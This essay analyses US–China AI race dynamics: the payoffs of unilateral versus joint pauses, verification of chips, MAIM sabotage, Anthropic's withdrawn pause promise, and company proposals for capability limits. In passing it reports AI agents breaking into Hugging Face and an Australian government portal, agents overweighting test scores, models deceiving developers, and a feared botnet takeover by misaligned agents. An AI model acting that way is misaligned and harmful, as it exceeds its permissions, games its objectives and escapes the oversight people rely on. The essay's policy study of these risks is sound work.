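How much a country would give up under the ban depends on which systems count as tools. Readers complained that Tegmark's definition covers any AI that people can control, which leaves open whether general-purpose assistants qualify. One warned that even a benign "superassistant" could write world-ending code in response to a single query. Tegmark answered that reasonable standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted assistants but allow more limited ones. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules that safety campaigners want would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. Requiring companies to prove that they can control a system might exclude many of the agents now on sale, which would affect the race much more.

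### Is China racing to superintelligence?

A lone American pause looks much better if China isn't trying to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think it is far from clear that the two countries are racing. They do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

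Rendall and colleagues quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story that China is racing is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats, had privileged access to information and stood to benefit from competitive policies. They add that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

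There is also evidence on the other side. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report with a headline about China starting to talk about superintelligence. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed calls for a slowdown. Chinese companies are only months behind American ones, and a government with a secret programme would have good reason not to talk about it. In his replies to readers, Tegmark said Chinese leaders seemed more concerned than Western ones about extinction from AI, but Noosphere89 thought the evidence for this was fairly weak.

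Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion is about who promotes the story, and Americans could promote it for selfish reasons even if it were true. The evidence seems to fit a country whose companies follow the frontier closely but that has no national effort to reach superintelligence first. This matters for a lone pause because a follower that depends on American models would have to slow down if the United States did, at least for a while, whereas a determined racer would catch up and keep going.

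American racing could also lead China to race. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to do so if the belief in a race takes hold. With the earlier payoffs and *q* at 30%, if A's choice has no effect on B, A should pause only if it puts the chance that B will race below 36%. But if B is sure to race whenever A does, racing is worth only 0.05 to A, and A should pause as long as the chance that B would race even if A paused is below 61%.

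The belief that China is racing could be self-fulfilling. If the United States speeds up because of it and China responds, American officials will see China racing and conclude that they were right. An official who says that China won't pause is therefore partly describing the effects of American policy, though nobody knows how strongly China would react, and its companies have commercial reasons to improve their models whatever the United States does.

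China might also respond with force, as Katzke and Futerman warn. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that lists a move against Taiwan among the possible responses.

### Amodei's limit on slowing down

Amodei's entente strategy called for democracies to scale up AI quickly, but by September 2026 he wanted them to slow down, for two reasons. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. He worried that within 6–12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

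Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to this immediately. Companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing would let companies continue to train models, but with enough time taken to make them safe.

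As Bauschard explains, Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He expects those projects to take alignment risks that American companies are careful to prevent. Even if the projects avoided disaster, he thinks a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

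If Amodei is right that Chinese builders would be less careful, an American pause could make *q*₂ higher than *q*₁. If he is also right about military domination, *L* is very low. A government that believed both should never stop alone. Slowing down while staying ahead is a different choice, because the United States could still win.

Slowing down makes the leader less likely to finish first, though. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of finishing first, the race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and the original payoffs apply. Racing at full speed then has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.26. If the leader slows until its rival draws level, its chance of finishing first falls to 50%, and slowing down is better only if the risk falls below 16%. The extra time might reduce the risk that much if it is as valuable as Amodei thinks.

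The AI Futures Project is also hopeful about slowing down alone. Its forecasters give an illustrative example in which a full-speed intelligence explosion has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and American regulation could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again. A 40% risk would still be appalling, and the example is of little use for judging a complete halt, because it assumes the United States keeps its lead.

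Amodei's plan has critics on both sides. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots and factories, and even an excellent model cannot produce drones without minerals, components and engineers.

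Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming that in China it will remain an obedient tool of the state. This is not quite fair, because Amodei allows that Chinese projects might lose control of AI, and that they might dominate others if they didn't. His assumption that they would be less careful is harder to defend. The Communist Party cares a great deal about staying in control and, as Tegmark points out, would lose power to an uncontrollable AGI just as the American government would.

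Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the worst outcomes more likely, but questions whether the AI industry should police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in first place might well benefit if everyone slowed down together. This possible benefit is a good reason for somebody other than Anthropic to set the pace, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

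### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

Anthropic previously promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules first published in September 2023, to stop in some circumstances even if its competitors did not. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

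Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

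Anthropic (2026) gave more reasons when it announced the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Finally, one company might not be able to achieve some of the planned safeguards alone, since a RAND report had called the highest level of protection against theft by foreign states "currently not possible".

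Unclear thresholds would also be a problem for governments. A country that promised to stop at a certain level of danger would have to decide whether it had reached that level, probably on disputed evidence, while its rival kept working.

The argument about less careful competitors is weaker for countries than for companies. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would continue at about the same pace, so the risk might barely fall and could rise. The American government could stop all three at once, which would take the leading developers out of the race and leave Chinese companies without new American models to copy.

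Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some now consider laboratories' safety promises worthless. In its defence, Anthropic says it recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. But it acknowledged in February that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while reckless ones continue, had not yet arisen. A promise to pause is most valuable as a signal when competitors are still racing, because keeping it then means losing ground to them. By withdrawing the promise before it was tested, Anthropic gave other companies less reason to trust its restraint.

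Anthropic's new policy includes promises meant to keep the company in line with its recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. Such conditional promises are a sensible approach to a trust dilemma, but they achieve little until developers can reliably check on one another.

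## What the argument says about pausing together

The claim that nobody wins the race is a much better argument for pausing together than for pausing alone. When both countries stop, neither can cause the catastrophe. If both think catastrophe is likely enough, each would rather keep a joint pause than break it, which is called a trust dilemma. No court or army then has to enforce the agreement, but each side has to be confident that the other will stop.

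### How sure each side must be

The original payoffs were 1 for a safe win, 0 for a safe loss, −1 for catastrophe and 0.6 for a joint pause. If B pauses, A loses 2*q* − 0.4 by racing. If B races, A gains (1 − *q*)/2 by racing too. With *p* as the probability that B will pause, A should therefore pause if

*p*(2*q* − 0.4) > (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/2, which is the same as *p* > (1 − *q*) / (0.2 + 3*q*).

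The table gives A's payoffs and the confidence it needs at three values of *q*.

| | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **A races, B pauses** | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| **Both race** | 0.05 | −0.4 | −0.85 |
| **A pauses, B races** | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| **How sure A must be that B will pause** | 64% | 20% | 3% |

The required trust falls as *q* rises, for two reasons. Breaking the pause lowers A's payoff by only 0.2 at *q* = 0.3, but by 1.4 at *q* = 0.9. Misplaced trust also matters less when *q* is high, because a rival that races ahead will probably lose control instead of winning. A government that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or pause should pause at any *q* above 0.36.

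Fear of defeat raises these thresholds, but by less as the danger grows. If losing is worth −0.9, the required confidence is 77% at *q* = 0.3, 32% at *q* = 0.6 and 6% at *q* = 0.9. A more severe catastrophe lowers the thresholds. If losing is again worth 0 but catastrophe is worth −9, a government that puts *q* at only 10% should pause if it is more than 43% sure that its rival will pause too.

At *q* = 1 the threshold is zero. Two governments that fully accepted Tegmark's claim would each have a reason to stop and no reason to cheat, so they would hardly need a treaty. An agreement is most useful when the danger is serious but uncertain, because each side then wants a joint pause but might still race if it doubts that the other will stop.

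That doubt can lead both sides to race even though both would have kept the agreement. At *q* = 0.3, B will race if it thinks A is only 50% likely to pause. If A realises this, it will race as well.

### When the governments disagree about the danger

A can use these thresholds to decide when to pause, but B may see the risk very differently. Suppose that A puts *q* at 60% and B puts it at 10%, which is low enough for B to race whatever A does. If A knows this, its expected payoff is −0.6 if it pauses and −0.4 if it races, so it joins a race that it thinks will probably ruin everyone. But if A thinks there is more than a 20% chance that B will pause, A should still pause.

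This is a version of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, the philosophers who named it, showed that it can arise even among well-intentioned people, because the most optimistic of them is most likely to have underestimated the harm.

The curse gets worse as more countries become able to build superintelligence. Suppose the true risk is 30%, high enough that nobody should break a joint pause, but each government has a 25% chance of mistakenly estimating it below 20%. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one government makes this error is 44% with two governments and 76% with five. It also becomes harder to trust that every rival will keep the pause. If ten rivals are each independently 95% likely to keep it, the chance that all of them do is only about 60%, below the 64%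 that A needs at *q* = 0.3.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend giving weight to what the others in a group think, for example by going ahead only if most of the group agrees. A government that is alone in wanting to build superintelligence should at least ask whether it has missed something. But the actors they describe all want the same thing, whereas a country that builds superintelligence hopes to gain at the others' expense. It therefore has less reason to defer to them, and a stronger motive to believe whatever lets it continue.

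In public, President Trump seems less worried about AI than Xi Jinping, although American officials usually cast China as the country that would refuse to stop. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Hyams (2026) writes in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* that Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, argued in September that AI threatens Communist Party rule and called for more control.

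This is weak evidence about either government's *q*. Chen may want tighter supervision of AI inside China without wanting the slowdown that the foreign ministry dismissed. But the evidence is a reason to doubt that Beijing would be the main obstacle to a joint pause.

### Evidence and conditional promises

If the governments disagree because they have seen different evidence, they could share it. At an estimate of 25% instead of 10%, B would keep a pause only if it was at least 79% sure that A would too. At 40%, it would need to be only 43% sure. The less worried government needs more trust to keep a pause, so evidence that raises its estimate helps an agreement more than evidence that further worries the other government.

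The most useful evidence would be about alignment itself, such as test results or cases where a model deceived its developers. Developers have reasons to hide such failures, and each government might suspect the other of exaggerating them to slow its rival down. Each side would probably need to repeat the other's experiments on its own models. Honestly reported evidence could also show that the risk is lower than A feared, which would reduce the need for a pause.

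A conditional promise could get B to pause without changing its view of the danger. Suppose A will pause for exactly as long as B does, and B knows that A would detect any cheating by B at once. B can no longer race alone, so it has to choose between a joint pause and a joint race. At *q* = 0.1, the pause is worth 0.6 and the race 0.35, so B pauses. B would pause even if it saw no danger of misalignment, because with these payoffs a joint race would still be worth only 0.5.

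This fails if B expects to win. Suppose B leads and has an 80% chance of finishing first. At *q* = 0.1, a joint race is worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62 to B, slightly more than the pause. B would prefer the pause only if it thought *q* was above about 0.11. A confident leader is therefore the hardest country to persuade, and the United States may be in that position, given its current lead. If so, China's offer to stop would change little unless American officials also became more worried about misalignment.

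### Checking chips and data centres

A conditional promise works only if each country quickly notices when the other breaks it. Suppose inspectors have some chance of detecting a country's cheating early enough for its rival to catch up, which makes the race even. If they miss it, the cheating country races alone. The table shows how likely detection must be to deter each kind of government from cheating.

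| The government's own *q* | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 80% |
| **5%** | 63% |
| **10%** | 44% |
| **15%** | 24% |
| **20% or more** | None |

Inspections also reassure the side that keeps its word. At *q* = 0.3, A needs to be 64% sure that B will keep its word if there are no inspections. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching B in time, the required confidence falls to 47%, and if they have an 80% chance, it falls to 26%. So inspections can make a pause possible even if they miss some cheating.

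Chips are the easiest things to check. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, record where each one goes, and look for unusual demand for power and cooling that might reveal secret data centres. China also has fewer chips to count, since its companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to an estimate Hyams cites.

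Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Companies use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions, and no government wants a rival's inspectors reading its code. Better algorithms also let developers do more with fewer chips. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that some of them still advanced the frontier. A treaty that capped the computing power used in training would have to lower the cap as algorithms improved, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects.

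Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian uses of AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and they say inspections have worked in the past under those conditions. Dasdan (2025) disagrees in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. He argues that nuclear, biological and chemical arms control succeeded under conditions that AI lacks, because AI's military and civilian uses are inseparable, more actors can enter the field, and nobody can reliably check what they are doing.

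Dasdan seems closer to the truth about how companies work now. OpenAI and Anthropic use the models they sell to build more powerful ones, so inspectors could not watch only a separate project and leave ordinary commercial work alone. Katzke and Futerman were imagining a national project, which might be easier to spot because of its size. But Dasdan's claim that checking is impossible is stronger than the argument needs, since the table shows that moderate chances of detection can be enough.

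In his broader case, Dasdan also assumes that each actor does better by racing, no matter what the others do. As evidence, he cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on controlling such weapons. This is a good example of an ordinary arms race, but we can learn little from it about what governments would do if they thought *q* was high, because a drone is a smaller threat to the army that launches it than a superintelligence might be to its builder.

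### Penalties and the threat of sabotage

A penalty can make up for poor inspections. Suppose that B puts *q* at 10% and has a 30% chance of being caught. Cheating is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.665, compared with 0.6 for keeping the pause. Any punishment that lowers B's payoff by more than about 0.22 when inspectors catch it would make cheating worth less than keeping the pause. The other countries could, for instance, cut off B's supply of chips or restrict trade. But sanctions work slowly, and they may not deter a country that expects to dominate the world within a year.

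In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang describe a faster kind of enforcement. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the model's training, and eventually bomb the data centres.

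Hendrycks and colleagues think states already have the means and the motive to do this. A rival that loses control of a superintelligence endangers everyone, and one that keeps control could use it to dominate other states. MAIM therefore treats the race as risky but winnable, and part of the reason to attack is fear that a rival might win. MAIM doesn't require states to agree about *q* or trust one another, which is an advantage when their beliefs are so far apart.

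The main objection is that sabotage could start a war. Katzke and Futerman describe how a government might talk itself into taking that risk. It might believe that a limited cyber or conventional attack could destroy enough of its rival's data centres and chip factories, and that the rival would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. They point out that a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, because it seems less dangerous to the attacker.

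The argument that nobody wins could itself encourage such an attack, because the more likely a government thinks its rival is to lose control of a superintelligence, the greater the risk of war it has reason to accept. Suppose that A puts *q* at 30% and discovers that B is racing. Joining the race is worth 0.05 to A. If sabotage is certain to restore the joint pause unless it leads to war, and war would be as bad as catastrophe, A should attack as long as the chance of war is below 34%. If A puts *q* at 60%, that threshold rises to about 63%.

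Nuclear deterrence is also a poor model for MAIM in that MAIM requires each side's data centres to remain easy to attack. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither side would be tempted to launch one. Under MAIM, a country could weaken the threat against it by burying its data centres or spreading the work across many sites, and rivals who saw this might strike while they still could.

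They would also have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Satellites can't detect an intelligence explosion, and a country might mistake ordinary commercial training for one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially likely when a country won't, or can't, credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Sabotage therefore seems more useful as a last resort to back up a treaty with clear limits than as a substitute for one.

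### The 2025 statement and the draft treaties

The best-known public call for a joint halt is the Statement on Superintelligence, which Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted without broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Bengio and Hinton.

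The statement's signatories want a ban that could end if the science improved. People can support this without believing that the race is unwinnable, as long as they think the present risk is too high, whether they put it at 10% or 99%. This makes the statement easier to sign than Tegmark's slogans. But it is only a few lines long and doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or how a country could check on its rivals.

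Draft treaties try to fill in those details. In one proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing power anyone can use to train a model. Members would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect, while ordinary uses of today's AI could continue. Checking is central because the proposal is designed for members that distrust each other. The research ban looks the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can develop a good idea with much less equipment than a training run requires.

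The drafters want to prevent the "premature" development of superintelligence. They treat the race as too dangerous to run now, but they don't say that nobody could ever build such a system safely. Katzke and Futerman mention proposals for a single international project, which make sense only if a careful builder could succeed and so rely on the haste claim.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The meeting between Trump and Xi in Washington in September 2026 produced nothing so ambitious. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes it as ending without a formal agreement on AI. Its main results on AI were the dialogue between the two governments and a planned channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely, although the Chinese account still calls the technology AI.

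On 10 November, Bessent said the talks would also cover how to keep advanced models under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the next round had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

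These arrangements assume that AI is risky but manageable. A warning helps only if there is time to act on it, so the channel is meant for failures that people can still correct. A country can report an accident without revealing whether it is racing.

A frank report of a serious failure through the channel might still raise the less worried government's estimate of *q*, and a quick explanation might keep a government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. According to CBS News, the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which would matter if either country sabotaged the other's data centres. The channel's usefulness will depend on whether governments are willing to report embarrassing failures. The OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government portal in June 2026 is a discouraging example, since Australia did not learn of the breach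 until September.

### Limits proposed by the companies

AI companies have been more specific than governments. In November 2026 Pachocki published figures showing how much OpenAI's models had improved since GPT-3.5 at predicting text, as measured by perplexity (or "loss", on a different scale). He proposed that companies adopt common perplexity limits and promise not to cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him acknowledging that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. Publishing them despite this disadvantage is a better sign of good faith than a promise alone.

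Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and these limits could rise as safety methods improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading company should be willing to say the same.

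OpenAI clearly thinks the race is risky rather than unwinnable. Its post *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", which would make little sense if nobody could ever control the technology. OpenAI's plan slows the race at certain points and lets it continue once the safeguards are ready.

The proposal lacks most of what would make a joint pause stable. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models for a time in September, even though this put it at a real disadvantage to its competitors. That shows some willingness to stop after an incident, but rivals would need to know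 that OpenAI would also stop when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

A cap on perplexity might also slow progress less than it seems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight models that were equally good at predicting text but came out at different times. Their general capabilities still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, because developers kept improving the later stages of training. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, giving safety researchers more time but not a pause.

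On the same day as OpenAI's post, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). These delays are short compared with an American lead of around six months, so they use up much less of it than a halt would. The delays make sense only if a little more care can make the next model noticeably safer, which is the haste claim.

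Kaplan replied to Pachocki for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. He wrote that "given our uncertainties about alignment", people must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. This claim is about risk and leaves open whether a supervised process could succeed. The exchange is a small example of a conditional promise working, since one company disclosed something valuable and its rival soon did the same.

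But Kaplan doubts that loss can serve as a limit on its own. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, and companies could easily manipulate it. It also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, so a company that had reached the limit would have a reason to do more of that training. Reinforcement learning may also be how the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in came to put so much weight on their test scores. A badly chosen limit could therefore push companies towards training that makes misalignment more likely.
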